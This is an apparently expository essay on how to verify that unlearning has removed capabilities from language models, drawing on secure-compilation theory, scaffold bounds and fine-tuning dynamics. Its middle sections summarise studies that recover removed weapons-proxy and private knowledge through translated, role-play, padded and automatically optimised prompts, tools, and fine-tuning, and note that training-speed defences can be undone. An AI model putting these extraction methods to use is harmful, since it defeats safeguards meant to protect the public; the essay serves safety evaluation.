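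Full abstraction preserves whether other code can tell two components apart, but it doesn't limit what either component does. Suppose a function takes a truth value, which machine code represents as 0 or 1. An otherwise perfect compiler adds an instruction to every such function to delete all files if the input is 2. Two equivalent functions remain equivalent after compilation, since both delete the files on 2. But the original functions could never delete anything, because no program in the original language can pass them a 2. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) prove in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* that full abstraction does not guarantee that a compiled program stays safe when linked with hostile code, even if the compiler is also correct.

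### Properties that hold whatever the context

Abate and colleagues therefore start from the properties that a program should keep. For them, a trace is the sequence of events between a complete program and the outside world, such as inputs, outputs and system calls. A trace property π is a set of allowed traces. A component P robustly satisfies π if

for every context C and every trace t, if C[P] can produce t, then t is in π.

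The context can be any code, including code written by an attacker. We call π a safety property if every violation of it shows up within a finite part of a run. One example is the property that a program never makes a certain dangerous system call.

Some requirements can't be checked one run at a time. Skorstengaard gives the example of a program that sets a public variable x to 0 if a secret number y is positive and to 1 otherwise. Each run looks harmless, and the leak appears only when we compare runs with different secrets. Requirements on a program's whole set of runs are called hyperproperties. Abate and colleagues add relational properties, which compare several programs.

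| Class | What a violation consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety property | The beginning of one run | The program never makes a dangerous system call |
| Trace property | One run, possibly infinite | Every request eventually gets an answer |
| Hyperproperty | A set of runs of one program | Secrets do not affect public outputs |
| Relational trace property | One run from each of several programs | On every input, A's output is less than B's |
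| Relational hyperproperty | Sets of runs from several programs | A and B have the same traces |

The classes lower in the table are generally harder to protect when a compiled program runs alongside hostile code. For trace properties, it is enough to stop the surrounding code from tampering with the program's data. Hyperproperties also require keeping the data secret, and relational hyperproperties require keeping the program's code secret as well.

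Abate and colleagues also give a test for whether a compiler preserves all robust trace properties. If the compiled program can produce a trace in some low-level context, the original program must be able to produce the same trace in some context written in the original language, so that every low-level attack has a counterpart in that language. The compiler that deletes files on input 2 fails this test.

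The same reasoning applies when a developer publishes a model's weights after considering only prompts. A guarantee about prompts would extend to fine-tuning if every result that fine-tuning could produce could also be produced by some prompt, but no property of a frozen model ensures this.

### Is the absence of a capability a safety property?

The claim that no context brings out X looks like robust satisfaction of a safety property. If X is a working exploit, the bad event is that the exploit appears in the output, so a single transcript containing it refutes the claim. Taken literally, though, the claim is false for almost any model.

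One reason is that a context can produce X by itself. A scaffold with a calculator will print 1081 for 23 × 47 whichever model it contains. Likewise, if the surrounding code in an ordinary program can make a dangerous system call, no component robustly satisfies the property that the call never happens. An operating system can solve this by recording which component made each call. Attributing an answer to a model's weights is much harder when part of the answer may have been in the prompt.

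Sampling is another reason, since even R will occasionally print 1081 at any temperature above zero. A developer can instead claim that the model succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, but no single run can refute that claim because it concerns the distribution of runs. This makes it closer to a hyperproperty.

Comparing U with R, as in the earlier reading of claim 2, deals with both problems, because the calculator and the lucky guesses help both models. The claim then concerns many runs of two models, so it belongs with the relational hyperproperties. However, the framework of Abate and colleagues would need probabilities to express it exactly.

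Full equivalence between U and R is also a relational claim, and it neither implies robust safety nor follows from it. Two exact copies of the original model are equivalent in every context, but both can multiply. A model that returns an empty answer to everything will never supply a product, but it isn't equivalent to R, because a question about the capital of France distinguishes them. If U and R are equivalent and R is robustly safe, then U is too, because C[U] and C[R] behave alike in every context C. A developer who relies on equivalence to show that U is safe therefore also needs evidence that R is safe.

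Equivalence also requires things that safety doesn't. Abate and colleagues consider it hopeless to hide every difference between two programs if the surrounding code can observe side channels such as timing, whereas these side channels don't affect safety properties. If a filter added ten milliseconds to every request it blocked, a customer who timed the responses could tell the product from one built on R, but would be no closer to getting the exploit.

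## Do results from ordinary prompts carry over to new prompts, scaffolds and tools?

Developers test a model on a limited set of prompts, then release it into software that may not exist yet. For frozen models, a mathematical guarantee can cover all such software, much as contextual equivalence covers every surrounding program. But it requires the unlearned model U and the oracle model R to have nearly the same next-token probabilities after every text, which ordinary tests can't establish.

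### A bound that covers every scaffold

The guarantee measures the gap between the two models after a text x by the total variation distance

d(x) = ½ Σ |P_U(w | x) − P_R(w | x)|,

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. This is the most by which the models can differ in the probability of any set of next tokens. It is 0 if their probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common.

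Suppose that d(x) ≤ e for every text x, and that a scaffold draws at most T tokens from the model in a run, counting every call, retry and line of hidden reasoning. Then for any outcome an observer might check, such as whether the run ends with a working exploit,

|P(outcome with U) − P(outcome with R)| ≤ Te.

To prove this, we can compare two runs of the scaffold, one with U and one with R, in which users and tools give the same responses to the same requests.

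1. Both models start from the same text.
2. Their next-token probabilities overlap in a share of at least 1 − e. We can therefore link the two draws so that they give the same token with probability at least 1 − e, while each model still follows its own probabilities.
3. If the tokens match, the scaffold does the same thing next in both runs, so the models again receive the same text and step 2 applies again.
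4. Each draw adds at most e to the probability that the runs have separated, which makes at most Te after T draws. Runs that never separate have the same outcome.

The proof holds whatever the scaffold does with the tokens, including choosing each prompt based on earlier replies, calling tools or running many copies of the model in parallel.

With e at one in a million and T at 100,000, Te is 0.1. If a scaffold built around R produces an exploit in 2% of runs, the same scaffold around U does so in at most 12%. But a team of agents on a long task can sample two million tokens, which makes Te 2. The bound is then uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A sharper bound, 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ, gives 0.86, which still allows a very large difference.

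The bound applies only to scaffolds that send text and receive sampled tokens, not to those that read the probabilities or fine-tune the model. The distance must also be calculated from the probabilities after the sampler has adjusted them. At temperature zero, a difference of one in a million can reverse the order of the two most likely tokens if they are almost tied, which raises d(x) to 1.

### Tests measure an average

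A benchmark measures a model's average performance on the prompts that testers chose. An upper bound on the model's capability has to cover its best performance on any prompt, including one that contains a password that unlocks the capability.

Testers can still get a result for a particular scaffold, because the proof uses d(x) only on texts that the scaffold sends. They can run the scaffold with R, save every text at which it draws a token, and measure how far U is from R on each. The sum of these distances over a run, averaged across runs, replaces Te. This requires access to both models' probabilities, and the result holds for that scaffold and that mix of users.

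An average measured on ordinary prompts gives a much weaker bound when carried over to new settings. Let K again be the largest factor by which any text is more common in use than in the tests, and let e now be the average distance in the tests. The bound is then KTe. If e is one in a million and K is 10,000, a scaffold that draws only 1,000 tokens already has a bound of 10, which is useless.

### Rephrased and adversarial prompts

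Real unlearned models score differently on plain questions and altered ones. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), an early black-box study, used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Unlearning cut Llama-3-8B's score from 71.0% to 3.0% on the English questions, but the unlearned model scored 37.4% when the questions were translated into Hindi. Guessing would score 25%, so the model was mostly failing to answer in English. The published figures imply that it answered about 5% of the English questions and got 59% of those right. In Hindi it answered about 77% and got 49% of those right, so translation raised the score mainly by getting the model to answer more questions.

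*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three model families, with questions recast as poems or conversations, translated, or preceded by irrelevant text. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for prompts that draw out the removed knowledge. One language model writes prompts, and a scoring step measures how much of the answer the unlearned model reveals. The best prompts go into another round, with up to 4,220 prompts per question in total.

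| Study | Benchmark and model | Unlearning method | Plain questions | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | WMDP-Bio, Zephyr-7B | ELM | about 30% | 57.3% |
| Jang and colleagues | WMDP-Bio, Zephyr-7B | RMU | about 30% | little change |
| Rybak and colleagues | WMDP-Bio, Llama-3-8B | six methods | 21–32% | 31–93% |
| Rybak and colleagues | TOFU, 1-billion-parameter Llama | seven methods | 0–4.75% | 8.25–60% |

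Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% before unlearning, so one kind of irrelevant text undid most of ELM's effect. The same text had little effect on RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the forbidden material. Jang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the right answer from the models' internal states. The classifiers succeeded on the ELM model once the irrelevant text was added, but failed on the RMU model with or without it. Four other methods also withstood the altered prompts, but those models had lost some general ability, which may explain part of their resistance.

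The highest WMDP-Bio figures from the automated search may be inflated by lucky guesses, because the search can try thousands of prompts on a four-option question. A model that guessed at random each time would be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. Lucky guesses are much less likely in TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors, because its answers are free text. Taking 1,000 samples without refining the prompt drew out between 1.75% and 45.25% of TOFU's answers, depending on the method, and refining the prompt raised every figure. But the model that writes the prompts sees the correct answer, so it can put hints in them.

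In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) asked the same unlearned models plain and adversarial questions. They had used four methods to remove facts about two fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark from Llama-3.2-3B. Three methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely a model's behaviour on the forget set matches an oracle model's. Prompts in eight adversarial styles, such as role play and appeals to authority, drew out the targeted facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts on average, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. Plain translations into seven languages leaked only 2.95%, by a different measure.

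The scoring was lenient, so unlearning may not have failed as completely as this result suggests. An AI judge rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the verdict on seven. Two of the other three were plausible but wrong answers that had been counted as leaks. Gupta and colleagues give no attack score for an oracle model, and some of the facts are easy to guess. In their main example, a prompt gets an unlearned model to say that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model trained on nothing about him might well guess that from his name.

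### Did the prompt supply the answer?

An optimised prompt may itself contain the answers it appears to uncover in the model. In the case described earlier, Feng and colleagues estimated that a 100-token string could hold about 1,500 bits, which is more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode the answers to 55% of the test.

A prompt would need less information than that. If it encoded the answers to 520 of the 1,300 questions at 2 bits each, or 1,040 bits in total, and the model guessed the rest, the expected score would also be 55%. This counts only the information a string could hold. The model would still have to decode the string, and the search would have to find one that the model could decode.

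Feng and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment on a model that had unlearned nothing. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to search for a string that raised the copy's score. When they put this string in front of the questions for the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The model never went through unlearning, so failed unlearning can't explain its higher score. Answers contained in the prompt may not explain it either, since the search used only seven questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A prompt that led a model towards a similar rule could add many points while containing almost no biology. The prompt could also have helped the model use knowledge it already had. The experiment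 shows that a higher score after a prompt search isn't enough to show that unlearning failed, but it doesn't establish what the prompt contributed.

The problem is more obvious with soft tokens, which are strings of numbers that someone with access to the weights feeds into the model in place of words. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) optimised soft tokens to make models produce answers from the TOFU dataset. Llama 2 needed an average of 2.95 soft tokens after training on the dataset, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after various kinds of unlearning. The original Llama 2, which had never seen the dataset, needed 3.07. The attack therefore can't show whether an unlearned model has kept the knowledge, because it works about as well on a model that never had it. A single soft token could even make a model print 150 random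 characters, which it can't have memorised.

Testers therefore need to give the same prompt to the oracle model, or to another model that never saw the material, as described earlier. That is enough for a prompt that a person wrote. A prompt optimised against U may fail on R because it exploits quirks of U, so testers should repeat the whole search on R with the same computing time and number of attempts. The program or person writing the prompts shouldn't see the answers to the questions used for the final score. Prompt length matters too, and Feng and colleagues recommend setting a limit in advance on how much information the attacker may inject.

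The test must also separate what a model knows from how it expresses that knowledge. As mentioned earlier, Feng and colleagues found scores of 53.9% for answer letters and 26.3% for written answers. Testers should report both scores and how often the model fails to answer, because a refusal and a wrong choice are different kinds of evidence.

Few of the recovery studies meet these conditions. The results for ELM come closest, because irrelevant text carries few clues to the answers and worked on ELM but not on several other methods. They are good evidence that the ELM model had kept much of the knowledge.

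### Knowledge from outside the weights

A model that has a search engine, or a document in its prompt, can give answers that its weights don't contain, and so can the oracle model. If e is zero, a scaffold that finds a dangerous procedure online and has the model apply it works equally often with U and R, but R with a search engine may already be too dangerous.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models close to real oracle models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They also created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the abstract was in the prompt. However, the questions only tested whether a model could find a fact in a passage, which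 is much easier than planning an experiment from several papers. They also point out that a model adds little danger if its user could run the same search and read the result without it.

Two other studies are consistent with this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions earlier work in which researchers filtered a model's training data to remove French, but could still get basic French from the model by including material in the prompt. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would learn few facts. A three-billion-parameter version scored 3.8% on a test of factual recall, against 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart. When these models had a passage to work from, their confidence predicted whether their answers were right better than ordinary models' confidence did.

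In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much removed knowledge models recover when given tools. They used an unlearning method called NPO to remove facts about famous people (the RWKU benchmark) or the Harry Potter books (MUSE), then connected the models to tools such as web search. They scored answers by how much they overlapped with the correct ones.

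| Benchmark and model | Original, alone | Unlearned, alone | Unlearned, with tools | Original, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| MUSE, Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 43.3 |
| MUSE, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 34.9 |

In two of the three cases, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. Most of that gain must have come from outside the model, since tools also raised the original model's scores. The comparison can't show whether the unlearned models had kept something that helped them search, because it didn't include an oracle model with the same tools.

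Adding a tool doesn't always raise the score. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave unlearned models with eight billion parameters a local search tool and a store of saved notes, again using TOFU. Search reduced the average score on the forget set from 29.7% to 12.9%, but it also halved the score on facts the models were supposed to keep, from 34.9% to 17.3%. One of the two models often returned an empty answer. The models were using the tool badly, so the lower scores on the forget set aren't evidence of better forgetting.

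The saved notes raised forget-set scores in five of six cases, in one from 16.8% to 30.1%. Lin and colleagues interpret this as memory restoring the removed facts. But according to a caption in the same paper, the notes contained no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the extra text must have helped in some other way. Their formal definition of successful unlearning uses the highest recovery score over all permitted prompts and tools, but they tested only four fixed set-ups.

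The reason for removing knowledge from a model determines whether the model should still be able to use that knowledge when someone supplies it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) considers private records and copyrighted text, which a user may have every right to paste into a prompt. It tested six unlearning methods on TOFU with the needed fact included in the prompt. All six made the models worse at using the fact, with losses from 15.5% to 100% on Gemma-2B. After RMU, one answer was just the syllable "den" repeated. This casts some doubt on RMU's good results against altered prompts, because a model that stops answering coherently whenever a topic comes up will fail the questions whether or not its weights still hold the knowledge.

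An oracle model would read the fact in the prompt and answer. Peng and colleagues brought their models closer to this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards answering as the original model would when the prompt contains the fact. For the three methods they modified, average scores with the fact supplied rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma-2B and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B, out of a maximum of 1. Scores without the fact changed by only two or three percentage points.

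For dangerous knowledge, a developer may want the model to fail even when it can look up the removed facts, although this makes U differ visibly from R. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* adds a second round of training that penalises the model for looking up those facts. With tools, this lowered the model's score from 68.6 to 47.5 on RWKU and from 29.8 to 15.8 on MUSE, still above the 9.7 it scored on MUSE without tools. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, to their filtered models, which then often failed the biology questions even when given the abstract. No model they tested resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

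## Why can fine-tuning separate models that behave identically?

The bound for scaffolds doesn't cover fine-tuning, even if the unlearned model U and the oracle model R agree exactly on every text. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the result depends on the original weights, not just the function they compute. Two models can compute the same function with different weights, so the same training step can affect them differently.

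The usual training method is gradient descent. It measures the model's error on some examples with a number called the loss. It then calculates how fast the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the weights, f for the output and L for the loss, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂f × ∂f/∂θ.

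The factor ∂L/∂f depends only on the output, so it is the same for U and R. The factor ∂f/∂θ measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight, and it can differ between models with identical outputs.

### A model with two weights

Consider a model that multiplies its input x by two weights, u and v, so that its output is uvx. We train it to output 1 when x = 1, with the loss ½(uv − 1)². The gradients are

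∂L/∂u = (uv − 1)v and ∂L/∂v = (uv − 1)u.

A training step with step size 0.1 changes each weight by subtracting 0.1 times that weight's gradient. The three models below all start with u = 0, so they output 0 for every x.

| Weights (u, v) | ∂L/∂u | ∂L/∂v | Weights after one step | Product uv after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 |
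| (0, 3) | −3 | 0 | (0.3, 3) | 0.9 |

Before training, the three models give the same output for every input, but one training step on one example is enough to tell them apart. The model that starts at (0, 1) needs 15 steps to pass 0.9. The model at (0, 0) never changes, because both its gradients are zero. A small random change to its parameters would let it train, but starting from (0.01, 0.01) it would still need about 60 steps.

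Suppose a model had the weights (⅓, 3), which give the right answer, and its developer removed the skill by setting u to 0. The other weight, v, is still 3 from the earlier training, so one training step almost restores the skill. But a model that never had the skill could also start at (0, 3) if it happened to get large initial weights. Fast relearning therefore shows that the weights differ in a way that matters for training, but not why they differ. To attribute fast relearning to leftover knowledge, an experimenter needs a comparison with an oracle model of the same design and similar initial weights. Lee and colleagues made such a comparison with models trained to match an oracle's outputs.

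### Contexts that can read source code

Some programming languages let a program treat another program's text as data, which can likewise separate programs that behave identically. By the context lemma, no PCF program can distinguish a function that computes x + x from one that computes 2 × x. But if PCF had an operation that returned the source code of its argument, a program could print 1 if that code contained a multiplication sign and 0 if it didn't. The two functions would then no longer be equivalent, even though neither had changed.

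*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) presents Mitchell Wand's 1998 theorem for a lambda calculus with two extra operations. One, called quoting, gives a function the encoded text of its argument instead of the argument's value. The other turns encoded text back into a running program. In this language, two programs are contextually equivalent if and only if they are identical up to the renaming of variables. For example, a function of x that returns x + x is equivalent to a function of y that returns y + y, but not to one that returns 2 × x.

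The theorem holds because a quoted program is a finished value that other code can take apart. If two programs differ anywhere, a context can quote whichever one it contains, check the place where they differ, and then halt for one and loop forever for the other.

Kavvos also gives an argument by Henk Barendregt that the ordinary lambda calculus can't define quoting. Let I be the function that returns its argument unchanged. The program II, which applies I to itself, computes to I. Any function in the language gives equal results for equal arguments, so a quoting function would have to return the same text for I and II, but their texts differ. For much the same reason, no scaffold can work out a model's weights from its outputs alone. It would calculate the same result for the models at (0, 1) and (0, 3) because their outputs are the same.

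Abate and colleagues use contexts that can read a program's code to show that comparisons between programs are easier to break than properties of a single program. For example, two programs might both copy a value from the context to the output and differ only in some code that never runs. Their outputs are equal in every context that can't read code, but a context that can read it can send 1 to one program and 2 to the other, making the outputs differ. Reading code gives a context no new power over a single known program, because the context's author could have written that program's text into the context beforehand. This doesn't work for a pair, because the same context has to be used with both programs. The claim that U matches R is also a comparison, so it can break in the same way.

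If contexts in the original language can read all code, which Abate and colleagues call full reflection, some of their criteria for secure compilers coincide. If one context reproduces an attack on program P₁ and another reproduces it on P₂, a single context can check which program it contains and behave like the matching one. A compiler that preserves every robust hyperproperty of single programs therefore also preserves those that relate any fixed finite number of programs. This makes the stronger guarantee easier to obtain, but it protects very few equivalent pairs because, as Abate and colleagues note, full reflection makes programs equivalent only when their text is identical.

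### Reading code and running it

John Shutt, who designed a programming language with operations of this kind, argued that the collapse depends on how one models evaluation. His *f-calculi and the theory of fexprs* (2007) contrasts two approaches. With implicit evaluation, which Wand used, the system runs every expression unless something marks it as data. With explicit evaluation, every expression is data until an instruction such as [eval T e] runs the expression T with the variable values listed in e.

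Shutt's blog post *Explicit evaluation* (2013) explains that, under explicit evaluation, a context can still distinguish the texts "x + x" and "2 × x". But the instructions to run them can be equivalent in every context, because no context can stop an evaluation that an instruction has scheduled, or turn the instruction back into text. The theory therefore contains useful equivalences between programs being run. Shutt concedes that Wand's theorem still holds for source expressions, which are equivalent in Wand's sense only if they are identical.

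A file of weights and a service that runs them differ in the same way. Anyone who has the files for (0, 1) and (0, 3) can tell them apart, but a customer who can only send values of x can't. Shutt's reply supports claims of equivalence between running services, but it doesn't help a developer who publishes the weights. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Such a customer could fine-tune each of the three two-weight models on one example, query the results and get 0, 0.1 and 0.9.

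### Differences that training ignores

A context that reads code can react to any difference in the text, whereas gradient descent uses the weights in one particular way, so many differences between them don't affect it. For example, a neural network can contain the equivalent of code that never runs. A hidden unit is a number that one layer computes and passes to the next, often using the ReLU formula, max(0, wx + b). Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1, w is 1, and b is −5 in one model and −7 in another. The unit outputs 0 for every input in both models, and small changes to w or b don't alter this. All the gradients for the weights into and out of the unit are therefore zero. If the models are otherwise identical, plain gradient descent on such inputs will never make their outputs on those inputs differ.

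Reordering the hidden units also makes no difference. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry, in the strictest sense, as a transformation of the weights that leaves the output unchanged for every input and every setting of the weights. *Flat oceans* (2026) explains why reordering qualifies. If we permute the units of one layer, we can apply the inverse permutation to the weights applied to their outputs. The two changes cancel because the activation function, such as ReLU, acts on each unit separately.

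To see what happens in training, we need to know how the gradient changes. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives the general rule. If an invertible transformation T preserves the function, the gradient at the new weights is the old gradient multiplied by the transposed inverse of T's matrix of derivatives. For a permutation, this transposed inverse is the permutation itself. The gradients are thus in the same new order as the weights, and with step size s,

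Pθ − s P∇L = P(θ − s∇L).

Reordering the units and then training gives the same result as training and then reordering them, so the two models still compute the same function after any number of training steps. If the training procedure makes random choices, it must treat all units alike, and the equality then holds for the probabilities of the results. The same is true of changing the signs of both weights in the two-weight model. One step takes (0, −3) to (−0.3, −3), whose product is again 0.9.

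The relation that pairs every model with its reordered copy is a bisimulation in the sense of process theory, where the states are the weights and each action is a training step on a particular batch of examples. It meets the definition because paired models have the same outputs and the same training step takes them to another pair.

### Differences that training magnifies

Rescaling preserves the function too, but it changes the effect of training. For a ReLU unit, we can multiply the incoming weights and bias by a positive number k and divide the outgoing weights by k. The output stays the same because max(0, kz) = k max(0, z). Kim describes the same freedom in transformers, the design behind most language models. An attention head in a transformer computes how much each token draws on the others by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by k and dividing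 the key weights by k changes no output, but it divides the query gradients by k and multiplies the key gradients by k.

The step from (0, 1) to (0, 3) is a rescaling with k = 3, which triples v and divides u, still 0, by three. Kim's formula for the change in such a product after one small training step is

−s(k²U + k⁻²V),

where U and V are the contributions from the two factors before rescaling. (U here is a number, not the unlearned model.) At (0, 1), U = v × ∂L/∂u = −1 and V = u × ∂L/∂v = 0. With s = 0.1 and k = 3, the formula gives 0.9, as in the table.

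Kim tested the effect on trained models, including versions of GPT-2 and a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters. The rescaled copies made the same predictions as the originals, but procedures that relied on their gradients gave different results. In one test, Kim used gradients to choose 22 attention heads to remove from ELECTRA, a language model trained here to judge whether film reviews were positive. Two copies made identical predictions before the removal, but the sets of heads chosen for them differed in four heads. Afterwards, one copy was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is about chance. The test involved pruning rather than fine-tuning, but both use the gradients that rescaling changes.

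Such large differences in scale may be uncommon in models that nobody has rescaled. In eight public models, Kim could balance the paired weights with factors between 0.837 and 1.077. However, some standard compression methods rescale the weights, so users can receive models that compute the same function but have different gradients.

The effect also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, adjusts each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Its first step with step size 0.1 moves u to 0.1 in both models, which gives products of 0.1 and 0.3. The natural gradient method corrects for how strongly the weights affect the output. It moves u to 0.1 in one model and 0.033 in the other, so both products are 0.1. Kim notes that the exact natural gradient is invariant to such changes in principle, but the approximations used in practice,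 which take less computation, may not be.

### Between equal functions and equal weights

For plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, the examples compare as follows.

| Pair of models | Same outputs now | Same outputs after any training | Same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model and a copy with reordered hidden units | yes | yes | no |
| Inactive units with b = −5 and b = −7 | yes | yes | no |
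| (0, 3) and (0, −3) | yes | yes | no |
| (0, 1) and (0, 3) | yes | no | no |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | yes | no | no |

Equivalence under fine-tuning is therefore finer than equality of functions and coarser than equality of weights. Models that are equivalent under fine-tuning must compute the same function, because an observer can train for zero steps and compare the outputs. Kavvos describes a similar range for ordinary programs, from observational equivalence to identity of text, with a notion in between that also counts the resources a program uses.

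Networks can produce the same outputs with very different hidden representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x for weight matrices W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but can greatly change the hidden layer. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task.

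By the rule for gradients, two of these networks train alike if Q only rotates or reflects the hidden layer, because its transposed inverse is then Q itself and the argument for reordering applies. If Q stretches the hidden layer, training can separate the networks. Braun and colleagues also show that, among the networks that solve a given task, those with the smallest total of squared weights differ only by rotations and reflections. Any two of these with the same number of hidden units would therefore train alike under plain gradient descent. Comparing outputs would be enough for this restricted class, although it failed for (0, 1) and (0, 3).

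An observer with access to the weights can also look for differences by adding noise to them. Braun and colleagues found that making a network robust to noise in its weights forces its hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task, while making it robust to noise in its inputs does not. In the two-weight model, random noise of about 0.01 in each weight changes the output at x = 1 by about 0.03 for (0, 3), 0.01 for (0, 1) and 0.0001 for (0, 0). The models rank in the same order as in the training example, because both effects depend on u² + v². In a large network, though, random noise is unlikely to move the weights in a direction that restores a lost capability, so a small response to noise would be weak evidence that relearning is hard.

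Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, find a related effect for Turing machines, simple idealised computers. They turn the machines' separate programs into points in a continuous space by giving each entry of a program some probability of being misread. The shape of the loss near a program then depends on which patterns of misreading would change its output. A program that corrects its own errors can produce the same output despite a single misreading, so the loss around it is flatter. Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian inference, which learns by updating the probability of each program as data arrive, can favour one of two programs that make identical predictions.

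### Different results and different costs

Two models can respond differently to every fixed training procedure and still be equally hard to retrain, because an attacker can choose the procedure. One training step of size s gives the model at (0, 1) a product of s and the model at (0, 3) a product of 9s, so the results always differ. But an attacker who can choose the step size can bring either model to a product of 0.9 in one step, using 0.9 for (0, 1) and 0.1 for (0, 3). The model at (0, 0) is harder to retrain, since no step size can move it.

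Claim 3 is that restoring a capability takes as much training as teaching it to R. To test this fairly, researchers should search for the best training settings for U and R separately. If they use the same settings for both, a difference in scale between the models could be mistaken for a difference in what they have retained.

A developer can also make a model harder to retrain without changing its outputs. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, describe a method called SpecDef that greatly increases how strongly some weight matrices stretch their inputs in certain directions, then adds layers that cancel the change. The loss becomes very steep in some directions, so training is stable only with steps too small to make progress in the others. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters,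 took less than 15 seconds.

SpecDef does not remove knowledge from the model, and its protection depends on what the attacker knows. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training with only a linear increase in the model's size. The proof applies to a broad class of methods that slow training. They suggest using such methods against accidental misuse, and conclude that stopping a determined attacker will require something other than controlling training speed.

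## How quickly do removed capabilities return under fine-tuning?

Models with two weights show that further training can make systems with identical outputs behave differently, but not how much this matters for a language model. Lee and colleagues tested this in a language model under conditions more favourable to unlearning than any developer could expect. They had a real oracle model and trained the original model to copy it until the two models' outputs were almost the same.

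### Copying an oracle

The experiment had a language version and an arithmetic version. In the language version, the original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The oracle model had the same design but was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic version, the original model was trained for 1,000 steps on English text and on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. The oracle was trained on extra English in place of the multiplication and division problems.

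Lee and colleagues then compared three models:

- R, the oracle model itself.
- U, the original model after training to give the oracle's probabilities on both the retain set and the forget set.
- F, a fresh model that started from random weights and learned to copy the oracle in the same way.

They measured the copying with the KL divergence, which for two sets of next-token probabilities P and Q is Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)). This is zero only if P and Q are identical. The divergence fell almost to zero for both U and F.

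Next they fine-tuned all three models on the forget set for 500 steps. They repeated this with several learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and took each model's best score across those rates at each point, as an attacker would. U learned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than R, while F learned at nearly the same speed as R. U was the fastest at every learning rate.

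The outputs of U and F both closely matched the oracle's, but only F was as slow to retrain as the oracle. Matched outputs are therefore not enough to establish claim 3. A developer who had seen only the outputs might have wrongly concluded that U, because it behaved like a model that never learned Korean, would take as much training to learn it. F's slow retraining also shows that copying an oracle does not make every model easy to retrain.

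The outputs of U and R matched very closely but not exactly, and the match was an average over the texts used. The total variation distance d, used earlier to bound what scaffolds can do, is at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.0002 on a given text still allows d to be as large as 0.01. Those small differences may have contained some trace of Korean that an observer could have found by reading the probabilities. The argument about exactly equal outputs relies on the two-weight example.

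The original model in the language experiment was trained on twice as much text as the oracle, which might make it quicker to learn anything. However, the arithmetic experiment gave the same result even though both models trained for the same number of steps.

Ordinary unlearning methods, which don't have an oracle to copy, did no better. One of them, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees forget-set text. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3% and left accuracy on addition and subtraction at 80%, but the model still relearned quickly. Distillation, which trains a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs, slowed relearning considerably.

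### A benchmark of eight methods

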